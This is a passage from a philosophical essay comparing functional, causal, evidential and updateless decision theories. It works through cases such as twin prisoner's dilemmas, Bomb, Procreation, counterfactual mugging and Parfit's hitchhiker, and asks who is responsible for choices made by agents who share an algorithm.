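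In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) renews the objection and adds a puzzle. You are in a prisoner's dilemma with someone who has been psychologically identical to you at every moment until now. She defects, and you are not basing your choice on hers. If you defect too, it seems you were running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. But if you cooperate, it seems you were running different algorithms, so you should have defected. Whether you share an algorithm therefore seems to depend on the choice that sharing one was supposed to guide. The puzzle can't arise for Carlsmith's deterministic twins, who never diverge, but it can for people whose past leaves open what they will do next.

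Defenders have several replies. One commenter on that essay proposes a test by which two systems run the same algorithm, in the sense that matters, if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The two calculators pass this test, whatever the minus sign means. The commenter admits that the problem must be hard enough for knowing one output to save you work, but says the test only has to find instances of yourself, and you don't yet know what you will do.

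The same commenter applies this to twins in a red room and a blue room. Their programs are written in two languages that are identical except that capital and small letters swap roles. Each twin can prove that translating a program between the languages never changes what it does, and that her reasoning stays valid if she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout. So she can conclude that if she cooperates, her twin does too.

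Another reply is that FDT requires the same function but not the same algorithm. Two methods of sorting a list can go through different steps and always return the same list. On this view, the foreign calculator does compute a different function, but that function includes the ordinary sum, so the two displays still vary together. A predictor's model might likewise give its answer in French. "Une boîte" is a different output from "one box", but the predictor only needs the two to correspond in order to decide whether to fill the box.

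In reply to MacAskill, Abram Demski argued that the problem also arises outside FDT, because anyone who thinks minds are computations needs facts about which computations are happening, if only to say whether an organism is suffering. He agreed that the abundance of mappings is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying theory, and said a successful theory would have to rule most of them out.

*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* (2020) defines the relevant dependence without comparing algorithms, through correlations that would still hold if the agent's source code were different. Suppose a predictor expects you to take one box because you are Scottish and Scots usually do. Her prediction doesn't depend on your code, because you would still be Scottish if you ran different code. If she had instead based her prediction on reading your code, it would change when the code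 did.

These replies deal well with the calculators, and the test of whether one output helps you work out the other probably deals with the economy too. If you could match the economy to your algorithm only by building a mapping after you saw what the economy did, knowing your own choice would not help you predict the economy. But this test makes sharing an algorithm depend partly on what a particular reasoner can work out. That is acceptable in a theory of choice, which has to start from what the chooser knows. It is harder to accept for blame, since a clever prisoner might count as sharing an algorithm with people when a slower prisoner running the same program would not, because the slower one could not see the connection.

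### Who is left to answer

Even if defenders can say which systems share an algorithm, it is doubtful that anyone can blame an algorithm. MacAskill points out that moral philosophers evaluate characters, motives and sets of rules as well as acts, and they could evaluate decision procedures too. It makes sense to call an algorithm a terrible way to make decisions, but blame involves more than a bad assessment. We blame people who knew or should have known what they were doing, and we expect them to explain themselves or make amends, whereas a mathematical function can't know anything or make amends.

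This seems to leave nobody to blame, because the person isn't in control and the algorithm that is in control can't be at fault. Soares doesn't discuss this problem. How serious it is depends on which of his two reasons for excusing himself we rely on.

He says that Omicron looked at an instance other than his. This reason excuses Twinky only from what happens through other instances, and someone else can answer for that. She can answer for her own confession, because it came through her. If a stranger who shares her algorithm also confesses, the stranger can answer for that confession. If the other instance is a few lines of reasoning in a predictor's head, the predictor can answer for what she does with the result.

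Soares also says that the algorithm controls him, but that would excuse far too much. Twinky could say that the algorithm made her confess in her own room, and hardly anyone would accept it. A greedy person can't escape blame by pointing out that greed is only one part of her, or that plenty of other people are greedy. Each of them answers for what their own greed led them to do. By his own account, Soares follows LDT because he has thought about it and likes the results, which makes its verdicts more his own.

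On its more defensible reading, then, Soares's view holds people responsible for much the same things as a view that holds them responsible only for what they cause, even though he makes the same choices as Carlsmith. Exact copies are the exception. If Twinky and her clone are one person until their experiences differ, she doesn't share responsibility for someone else's confession, because she made both. This also removes the difficulty of adding up the deaths in Leslie's mirrored universe, since on Soares's view one murderer made one decision and killed two people. But by the time anyone blames the two prisoners, they may have had different experiences, which would make them two people who both remember confessing. Whether each is then responsible for one confession or both is a question about personal identity that decision theory doesn't settle.

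There are also ways to accept FDT's advice without leaving the person out. Schwarz wonders why an FDT agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood about her algorithm when she could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility. She would then be imagining a difference in herself, and people do receive credit and blame for what they are like. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) recasts the same advice as a way of honoring your past self's commitments, so it is still a person who makes a commitment and keeps or breaks it.

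A suggestion made in response to Soares's notes applies more directly to the prisoners. It treats the shared algorithm as an adjudicator that is built from what the parties know about each other and that each party allows to influence her actions. Twinky could not then excuse herself by saying that the algorithm decided for her, because she let it decide. Her clone also let it decide, and would be responsible for having done so.

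## The view that you answer only for what you cause

A causal decision theorist also holds the clone responsible for its own confession, without needing an adjudicator. She thinks the match between the prisoners' answers gives Twinky no reason to stay silent. Lewis argues that a prisoner who confesses is better off than she would have been if she had stayed silent, because her choice does not affect whether her partner confesses.

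She still owes Carlsmith an explanation of why someone who wants money should choose by figures that she knows to be poor forecasts.

### Doing good and getting good news

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), imagines a game show on which you play for charity. One door has $10,000 behind it, and a second has either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may open both doors or only the second. Before the show, software analyzed your social media accounts, and the producers put the million behind the second door only if the software predicted that you would leave the $10,000. The software is right 51% of the time.

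Under EDT, opening one door is worth $510,000 and opening both is worth $500,000, so you open one. Your charity then gets $10,000 less than if you had opened both, whether or not the million was there. In exchange, you get slightly better news about what the producers did.

Gallow separates two things you learn when you suppose an act A. Let K stand for the facts that the act does not affect, C for the facts that it does, and D for how much you want the result. The evidential value of the act is then

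Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K & A) × D(K & C & A),

where the first sum runs over K and the second over C. The term P(K | A) carries news about what the world had already provided, and P(C | K & A) carries news about what the act brings about. CDT replaces the first with plain P(K) and keeps the second.

If b is your probability of opening both doors, then under causal decision theory opening one door is worth $510,000 − $20,000b and opening both is worth $520,000 − $20,000b. Both values fall as b rises, because you become surer that the million isn't there, but the gap between them stays at $10,000. So the causal theorist can tell Carlsmith that only the gap matters to her choice, because it is what she adds by choosing one act over the other. For Carlsmith's program, the gap is $1,000 in favour of keeping the money, whatever it expects its copy to do.

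EDT can even give you a reason to avoid information. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, in which you must pay a fee to avoid looking inside the opaque box before choosing. A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking is a sign that the box is empty, and she expects $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and expect $900,000. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look, even though looking cannot affect what is in the box. Followers of FDT avoid the fee, but only because they would still take one box after looking, leaving behind a thousand dollars they can see.

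Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this depends on what the parent knows. A parent who didn't know what was in the boxes would hope she took one, but a parent who knew when she didn't would hope she took both. Similarly, a friend of Twinky's who has read the clone's statement will hope that Twinky confesses, whatever the statement says. I think this is the causal theorist's most persuasive argument, since the friend wants only what is best for Twinky and knows more than she does. But if the clone has stayed silent, the friend can also be nearly certain that Twinky will, so the friend is hoping for something that won't happen if the copies are exact.

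### A good disposition and an irrational act

A causal theorist can still think well of people who cooperate. MacAskill suggests global CDT, which applies CDT to characters, rules and dispositions as well as to acts. On this view, defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be right to be the sort of person who cooperates. You might face the same people again, they might offer you chances only if you have cooperated before, or they might be able to tell what you are like. These are all ordinary effects of having a cooperative character. MacAskill sees no contradiction here, because it is the act of cooperating that is irrational and the disposition behind it that is rational to have.

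Twinky will never play again, so for her it matters more when she acquires the disposition. Suppose she learns on Monday that someone will copy her on Tuesday and that the police will question both copies on Wednesday. If she can make herself unable to confess before she is copied, the clone will inherit the inability and each of them will serve one year instead of five. Binding herself on Monday causes this outcome, so CDT recommends it. On Wednesday, binding herself would have no effect on the clone and would only stop her from confessing, which is her better option. A causal theorist therefore sees a reason for her to bind herself only before the copying, while Carlsmith considers his argument just as good afterward.

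Schwarz suggests another way to make cooperation rational: keep CDT but change what the agent cares about. If Twinky minded the clone's years in prison as much as her own, silence would never be the worse choice for her. If the clone confesses, the two of them serve ten years in total whatever she does. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if she is silent too, and ten if she confesses. If she is sure the clone will stay silent, she can care less about the clone's years and should still stay silent, as long as she gives each of them more than a ninth of the weight she gives a year of her own.

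Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares about others. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise. Concern for others may also explain some of the appeal of cooperating with a twin. People who feel that Twinky ought to stay silent may be thinking of what her confession does to her clone's sentence, even though in the story she doesn't care about it.

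*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that global CDT fails in situations you couldn't have taken into account when you formed your dispositions. A follower of FDT can work out on the spot what it would have been good to commit to. The causal theorist can accept this, since she never claimed that a good disposition would be available for every situation.

### Procreation

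Schwarz devised a case called Procreation to show that FDT can make its followers' lives worse. A man is wondering whether to have a child. He is certain that being a father would make him miserable, though he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his own father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Under CDT he stays childless, because nothing he does now can affect whether his father had him. EDT gives the same answer if he counts his own existence among his observations, since staying childless then can't be evidence that he was never born. Under FDT he has the child, because if FDT recommended childlessness, his father would probably have had no children and he himself would probably not exist.

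Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose the man rates a contented life at 100, a miserable one at 40 and never existing at 0. Suppose he would certainly exist if FDT recommended having a child, and would have a 30% chance of existing if it didn't, perhaps because his father didn't really follow FDT. FDT then scores fatherhood at 40 and childlessness at 30, so he chooses a life worth 40, even though he already exists and could have had one worth 100.

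FDT's defenders often point out that people benefit from having the right disposition. For example, people known to refuse blackmailers receive fewer threats. But in Procreation, the son exists because of his father's disposition, not his own. FDT counts this as a reason for the son to have a child because it evaluates his choice by what would follow if FDT in general gave a different answer.

In *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn calls the case unfair because it stipulates that the father followed FDT whatever theory the son follows. In Heighn's revised version, father and son follow the same theory, so FDT followers have children and live miserably, while CDT followers are never born. When an opponent said that the son in the original case could do better by following CDT, Heighn answered that the son had to choose whether to have a child, and that following CDT wasn't one of his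 options.

That answer is awkward for a defender of FDT, because causal theorists give the same answer about Newcomb's problem, where you choose between boxes, not dispositions. The revised case shows that it's good to have a father who follows FDT. But any man who faces the choice already exists, and he would still be happier without a child.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story is incoherent. If the father faced exactly the same choice, then so did the grandfather, and so on back to some first ancestor who had no such reason to have children and would have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that he didn't mean his cases to be deterministic, and that he couldn't see how followers of FDT do better in Procreation, even statistically.

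### Bomb

In MacAskill's case Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

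Under CDT and EDT, you take Right and pay the $100 because you know the bomb is in Left. Under FDT, you take Left. If your algorithm's output were Left, it would have been Left in the simulation too, and the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty. People who take Right pay $100, while those who take Left pay nothing but burn to death once in a trillion trillion times. If you value your life at $10 million, that risk costs you a tiny fraction of a cent. By this reckoning, Right is better only if you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

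MacAskill thinks any acceptable decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know what state the world is in and what each act will get you, you should choose the act that gets you most. FDT violates this principle. He says a similar principle for near certainty would do just as well, in case nobody is ever completely certain of such things.

His description leaves out what the simulated chooser sees. One commenter pointed out that if the simulated chooser sees no bomb, it will take Left, so a bomb in front of you proves that the predictor made a mistake. Even a defender of FDT can then take Right. The disagreement arises only if the predictor works out what you would do on seeing the bomb, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case this way.

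FDT's defenders mostly accept that you should take Left. Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. It quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's argument to calling the victims of a plane crash morons for boarding. We should judge the passengers by what they knew when they boarded, and they didn't know the plane would crash. But the chooser in Bomb is more like someone who sees from the gate that the wing is on fire and boards anyway because flying is usually safe.

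Nesov has a better reply. He thinks the case misleads people because they assume the situation it describes is real. In his view, your policy helps determine whether the situation ever arises, and a predictor can work out how you would respond to a bomb you never see. Another commenter protested that if something is happening to him, it is real by definition. Nesov answered that seeing it happen doesn't prove it is happening, because a predictor running your algorithm would produce the same experience. This is close to saying that you might be the simulation. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski adds that nobody should state a decision problem without saying how people come to be in it. He would judge a theory by how its followers do across that whole process, and by that standard taking Left is best.

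A causal theorist can accept Demski's arithmetic. If she could have changed herself before the predictor ran the simulation, she would have become someone who takes Left, since that would have caused the box to be empty. But she disagrees about what to do once the bomb is there. The *Reframing* post nearly concedes her point, because it doesn't insist that taking Left is rational. It presents the act as loyalty to an earlier commitment, but MacAskill's chooser never made one.

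### Why aren't you rich?

The objection that has troubled causal theorists most is that they predictably end up worse off. They mostly get a thousand dollars instead of a million in Newcomb's problem, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma they serve longer sentences than twins who stay silent. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), stress that anyone can see this in advance. If you know before you choose that people who take one option do better, it seems odd to call the other option rational.

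The objection gets its usual name from Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had already reserved the riches for the irrational. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021), compares the options each group had. One-boxers who got a million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and two-boxers who got $1,000 would have had nothing if they had taken only one. He imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would take the CDT supporters' better meals as evidence for CDT.

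Wells has a case that is closer to Newcomb's problem. An observer puts the million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets rich. Green, who doesn't, takes both and stays comparatively poor. Yet Blue gives up $1,000 a month for nothing, while Green does as well as he can. Wells says the same about a Newcomb predictor who relies on a brain scan and rewards people with the trait that one-boxers tend to have. The cases differ in that the brain trait goes with taking one box, whereas Green's eye colour has nothing to do with how he reasons. But taking one box today can't give you the trait, just as it can't give Green blue eyes.

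Carlsmith thought the twins' case ruled out the standard excuse because nobody in it is rewarding irrationality. I think a version of the excuse survives. A prisoner whose clone stays silent chooses between one year and none, and a prisoner whose clone confesses chooses between ten years and five. Prisoners who stay silent do better because their clones also stay silent. But their clones do so because they reason the same way, and Carlsmith finds this hard to ignore.

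Lewis had hoped everyone could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality. He found that one-boxers can consistently deny this, and regretfully called the dispute a standoff. Suppose a predictor convincingly announces that she will leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that is irrational under evidential decision theory (EDT). Making that choice would then be the best news you could get, which makes it rational under EDT, so the story contradicts itself. Followers of EDT can lose by being rational only if the loss surprises them, whereas two-boxers expect it.

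Schwarz traces the standoff to a disagreement about when two people face the same choice. He says they do only if everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the box, and by that standard two-boxers always do better. Ahmed's standard is based on what the agents know, and by that standard one-boxers do better. Schwarz admits that neither he nor Ahmed can defend his standard without assuming his own theory, and he says the same about FDT's defenders.

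Wells tries to avoid the problem by giving everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gets you nothing extra. A predictor guesses which option you will choose and sets a light. She turns it on if the box holds the check and she expects you to take it for free, turns it off if the box holds the invoice and she expects you to pay, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide. Before you choose, you can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to look.

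If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, paying for the box is worth $3,000 under EDT and taking it for free is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 and taking it for free loses $4,000. So a follower of EDT who looks at the light will pay either way and lose $2,000 on average. Because she foresees this, she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, which leaves her with an average loss of $1,000. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The follower of EDT can't blame her loss on worse opportunities, because the coin's odds are the same for everyone. The case isn't an objection to FDT, since its followers would also take the box for free.

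Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that such comparisons prove much. In his example, a demon tries to guess the result of a coin toss from the player's move. Followers of EDT average 42 points, and followers of Gallow's version of CDT average 127. But if Weatherson cuts one payoff from 400 to less than 60, followers of EDT do better, even though that payoff isn't part of the only decision on which the theories disagree. He concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently use the argument from riches. He leaves open whether followers of FDT can, because they already judge acts by more than what can still happen.

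CDT also has trouble in cases where nobody has reserved anything for anyone. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death perfectly predicts where you will be, and you can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Under CDT, the surer you are that you will stay, the better fleeing looks, and the surer you are that you will flee, the better staying looks. If you value your life at $1,000, you settle at a 50.05% chance of staying. You die either way, and about half the time you also waste a dollar. Gallow thinks less predictable versions of this case show that CDT needs revising. He would let you consider the evidence your choice gives you about how much good it will do, but not about how good things already were, and he still opens both doors on the game show.

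### Whose choices they are

The causal theorist gets from CDT to a verdict on blame by adding the premise that people answer only for what they cause. Wells remarks that we don't blame people for being dealt a bad hand or praise them for being dealt a good one. He is discussing how to judge whether a choice was rational, but the remark applies at least as well to blame. On the causal view, the clone's confession is part of the hand Twinky was dealt, and the clone alone answers for it.

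Twinky still answers for the five years that her confession adds to the clone's sentence, and the clone answers for the five that its confession adds to hers. The total they answer for matches the ten years they serve between them, whereas the totals for the deaths in Leslie's mirrored universe did not match.

In Procreation, the father alone answers for having had his son. He may also bear some responsibility for what the son decides, if he taught him to reason that way, but the son can't have taught his father anything before being born. But on Carlsmith's view, control could run both ways if the two men reasoned enough alike. A son who chose to have a child would then be helping to settle whether his own father had one, though it would be strange to give him credit for that.

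On the causal view, Twinky can be partly responsible for the clone's confession if she helped to cause it. Suppose she knew on Monday that someone would copy her, could have made herself unable to confess, and chose not to. The clone still chose to confess, but it did so partly because of what Twinky decided on Monday.

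## Choosing a policy versus choosing a single act

Some decision theorists think Twinky never needed to bind herself on Monday, because on Wednesday she can still ask which rule she would have wanted to be bound by, and follow it. She is then choosing a rule for every situation she might find herself in, rather than a single act for the one she is in now.

The two questions can have different answers even in a story without copies or predictors. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case devised by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her and each piece is worth its share. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden and she loses 10. Whatever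 she does about the other pieces, she is better off accepting the one in front of her. So she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she had followed the rule "take the first hundred and stop", she would have ended up with almost 1.

Arntzenius and his co-authors think Eve reasons well and merely lacks the ability to bind herself. Meacham rejects that excuse. He counts it against a theory if it leads people to disaster whenever they can't bind themselves.

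### A coin that has already landed

Eve would have benefited from a better rule herself. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case without even that benefit. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tells you that she tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because it landed tails. If it had landed heads, she would have predicted whether you would pay if asked, then given you $10,000 if you would and nothing if you wouldn't. You will never meet her again, and nothing good will come of paying.

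Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, the act of paying costs $100. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused, and both CDT and EDT would have recommended signing. But you first hear of the game when Omega tells you the result. Under both theories you now refuse.

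One commenter defends paying by imagining that Omega tells you the coin landed heads, but you get nothing because you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays on tails, and to be that sort of person, you have to pay when the coin lands tails. Another commenter replied that this argument treats heads and tails as equally likely, even though the coin has already landed. Both seem right, because the first is evaluating a policy and the second is evaluating an act.

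A third commenter gave an everyday version of the case. Two lottery tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 of his own money on one of them for you, and it loses. Several people thought you would owe him the $100, but they may have been thinking about debts rather than policies. Bob did you a favour, and you will probably want him to do you others, whereas Omega did nothing for you and is no worse off if you refuse to pay.

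Others have proposed a symmetric version in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. People who pay gain $9,900 for certain, and people who refuse get nothing. This is a weaker argument for updateless choice than it looks, because someone who expects to reason the same way after either result can treat paying as evidence that she would have paid after the other. That evidence would be weaker if Omega asked for $200 after one result and $100 after the other.

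### Dai's updateless rule

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a rule, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), under which you pay Omega without having promised anything. In it, an agent has a decision algorithm S. Its input includes all her memories and observations, and its output is her action. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S at various points. The agent doesn't know which program describes her world, so she gives a weight to each program on a list of candidates.

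To evaluate an output, she works out how every program on the list would run if S gave that output on that input. She multiplies the value of each run by the program's weight, adds up the results, and chooses the output with the highest total. The weights come from her initial beliefs, and she never revises them.

Suppose she has $100 when Omega asks. If her algorithm outputs "pay" on the input "the coin landed tails", she ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If it outputs "refuse", she has $100 either way. Before the toss, paying was therefore worth $4,950 more on average than refusing.

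This is why she gives up money for the sake of a branch that she knows did not happen. As in FDT, her observation only tells her which question she is answering, and Omega would have consulted her answer to that question if the coin had landed heads. She still gives the heads branch the half weight it had at the start. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) compares this to utilitarian concern for everyone's welfare, with your possible selves in place of other people.

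An updateless agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red. Her best rule is to give the proportion of red among the remaining balls, as an ordinary updater would. The two agents would answer differently only when something in another branch depends on her answer in this one.

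If you compare the policies of paying Omega and refusing but consider only worlds where the coin landed tails, paying is still $100 worse. MacDermott and colleagues therefore separate two steps, both of which are necessary for someone to pay: choosing a rule instead of an act, and no longer conditioning on what you have observed. They also treat FDT as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of causation, so a person could accept updatelessness without accepting anything about shared algorithms.

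In Dai's first version, the agent chose one output at a time, which caused trouble when she had to coordinate with herself. Suppose you press a red or a green button, forget which, and then choose again, knowing that it is your second turn. You get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If you think the chance that you pressed red the first time is above two-thirds, red is the better choice now, even though the best plan was green twice. Dai later changed the rule so that the agent chooses her whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once.

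Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who chooses a policy can pick one that acts exactly as she would if she conditioned on her observations, whereas an agent who always conditions on her observations can't follow every policy. So choosing a policy can never do worse, but only if we measure success from the standpoint at which the agent chose it.

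Another argument for UDT is that its followers don't want to switch to a different decision theory. A follower of CDT or EDT who foresaw Omega's game would want to change how she makes decisions. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent who picks her whole policy in advance never strictly prefers to modify herself, provided that outcomes depend only on her outward behaviour. They don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent who settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self to work anything out.

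Something similar happens in a card game without a predictor, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats as equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it. She would prefer people not to think it is high. If she always shows low cards, however harmless that seems on a single deal, people can infer that any card she hides is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide low cards too, accepting a small loss when she draws low for the sake of a deal that did not happen. People who answer "no comment" even when the truth would help them are doing much the same.

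### Parfit's hitchhiker

Soares reaches some of the same choices through different reasoning, which he explains with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert without money and will die unless someone drives you to the city. A selfish driver who is an extremely accurate predictor will take you only if he expects you to withdraw $10,000 on arrival and give it to him. Once you are in the city, he can't make you pay.

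Under CDT and EDT you wouldn't pay, since you would already be safe, so the driver leaves you in the desert. Under UDT you pay. If the driver correctly predicts whether someone would pay 97.5% of the time, people who would pay survive 97.5% of the time, and people who would refuse survive 2.5% of the time. Paying is the better policy for anyone who values their life at more than about $10,263.

Soares would pay too, but not because he had committed himself. He rejects the implication of MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs that he is giving up a sure $10,000. He thinks that if the driver predicted accurately, being in the city and not paying, as his critic imagines, is no more possible than confessing while your exact copy stays silent.

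Soares compares it to an odd offer. You may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk. Which do you choose? If you took the cookie, the description of the offer would be false, and nobody has told you what you would get in that case. In the hitchhiker's case, you do know what you would get, because people who wouldn't pay die in the desert. So when Soares stands at the cash machine and imagines walking away, he imagines himself dead, and compares that with losing $10,000.

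Real drivers make mistakes, so he divides the case in two. Perhaps there is a 95% chance that the driver reasoned correctly and a 5% chance that the driver blundered and did no better than a coin toss, which makes the driver right 97.5% of the time. Everyone agrees that you should keep the money if the driver blundered, and on how to combine the two cases, so the only remaining dispute is about what to do if the driver reasoned correctly.

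Carlsmith asked whether someone at the cash machine could reason in the opposite direction. If she doesn't pay, the driver must have blundered, and in that case it's fine not to pay. Soares replied that this reasoning is consistent but treats the driver's accuracy as under her control, and that people who reason this way should expect to die the next time they are stranded. Carlsmith also expected critics to say that Soares is wrong about what would happen, which might be worse than having a strange view about what is rational. Soares agreed that this would be a fair objection. It is a serious one, since a person who remembers the drive has excellent evidence that she will still be alive if she walks away.

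Soares's argument doesn't extend to Omega's coin toss, because Omega asks for $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whether or not you would pay. Refusing therefore contradicts nothing in the story. Someone could pay the driver for Soares's reason and still refuse Omega, unless they also give weight to what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, which they know it didn't.

Carlsmith would be happy to pay the driver, though he suspects that gratitude and promise-keeping influence his reaction. He suggests replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious machine whose goal is for you to burn the money, and which destroys itself before you reach the ATM. He also thinks much of the dispute may be verbal, since everyone agrees that it's good to be someone who pays, and the only question left is whether to call the payment itself rational.

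### Which standpoint?

Carlsmith's larger worry about updateless choice is that the best policy depends on the standpoint from which you judge it, and he doesn't know how to pick one. You could judge it from just before Omega's toss, or from your childhood, when you may have belonged to a religion that you now reject. You could even judge it as a soul waiting to be born, who perhaps doesn't know any arithmetic. Perhaps nobody has ever occupied the standpoint that the mugging seems to require, because you never knew about the game without also knowing how the coin had landed.

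It is also hard to say what someone at such a distance would choose. She might want you to pay the driver, or to refuse every lift so that your younger self would have had less reason to wander into deserts. These theories can require you to give up money for certain, which Carlsmith doesn't consider a decisive objection. But once you accept such losses, you can no longer reject a proposed policy just because it requires one.

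Meacham would start from your initial credences, the degrees of belief you ought to have with no evidence. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, instead looks for the earliest physical thing that carries out your way of deciding. For a computer program this is the original source code, and for a person it is some collection of neurons. You then ignore whatever you learned between the time that thing first existed and the act. In Barnett's version of the mugging, you risk $5 for a chance at $1,000,000, so the policy of paying is worth $499,997.50 and you should pay.

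Barnett combines this with ordinary causation, so the theory needs no shared algorithms. If a program's source code is dated, it is clear enough when its way of deciding was first in place. A person's way of deciding forms gradually, and there may be no moment when the right neurons were first in place.

Barnett also shows that you shouldn't always act as though you had followed the best plan. In one example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you get $100 off if you registered your interest last year. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. Now you can't remember whether you registered. If the chance that you did is p, joining is worth 100p − 50 dollars, so you should join only if p is at least a half. Someone who did her part of the best plan would join whatever p was. Barnett argues that a carefully stated policy theory avoids this mistake,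 but the standpoint then has to allow that you may have acted badly in the past.

Demski and colleagues offer a more principled answer for some cases. They change the mugging so that the coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. Omega asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives you $100 if it lands tails and you would have paid on heads. In one version, Omega bases her decision on what you would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. You should then pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If twenty practice tosses have all landed heads, the chance that the next toss lands heads is 21/22, and paying loses $5 on average.

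In the other version, Omega considers everything you might have seen and gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. You should then pay regardless of what the practice tosses showed. So someone who follows UDT takes a piece of evidence into account exactly when Omega uses it in her prediction, and they don't have to choose a standpoint by taste. But they still need some initial beliefs about what sort of predictor they might meet.

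Those beliefs can change the answer. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, a predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet one or the other, the policy of paying is better only if the chance of No-mega is below about 33%. A strictly updateless agent can't disregard No-mega after meeting Omega, though doing so seems natural. The usual reply is that a predictor who rewards payers is about as likely as one who rewards refusers, so these remote possibilities cancel out. This is plausible for invented predictors like No-mega, but it isn't guaranteed in general.

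In a similar example from Abram Demski, you initially give yourself a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. You are born on Earth, where there are no such lizards. Under UDT you still refuse to pay Omega, because the lizards would reward that policy in Lizard World. Demski concludes that people who say UDT recommends paying are assuming initial beliefs that include nothing like the lizards.

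### Paying for ever

Demski also considers a version in which Omega returns every week forever, explains that she is using the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. If the coin had landed heads, she would have brought you $10,000 each week that you would have paid on tails.

From the original standpoint, each week's deal is worth $4,950, so if you should accept the first, you should accept them all. After a hundred weeks you have paid $10,000 and received nothing. Demski expects that by then many readers who paid willingly at first will feel foolish. It's hard to say why, because the calculation for the hundredth week is the same as for the first. Perhaps those readers never accepted the calculation, and made the first payment only because it was too small to matter.

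A defender can say that an updateless agent departs from what is best in her own branch only when she has a good enough reason in another. Demski answers that the reason is only as good as the beliefs she started with. People aren't born with sensible, complete beliefs about how likely everything is, and they don't know exactly what their starting beliefs were. He considers requiring agents to update on each fact eventually, which would end the payments, but he isn't sure this is necessary for rationality. He also considers letting different hypotheses bargain with each other, in which case you might give up $100 once for the sake of the heads branch but not agree to do so without limit.

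### A digit of pi

Nesov stipulated that his coin was deterministic, so that you couldn't pay for the sake of copies of yourself in quantum branches where it landed heads. Carlsmith goes further and replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega picks a digit that neither of you knows. If it is odd, she will ask you for $1,000. If it is even, she will give you $1,000,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid had it been odd. It turns out to be odd. Before you learned the digit, the policy of paying had an expected value of $499,500.

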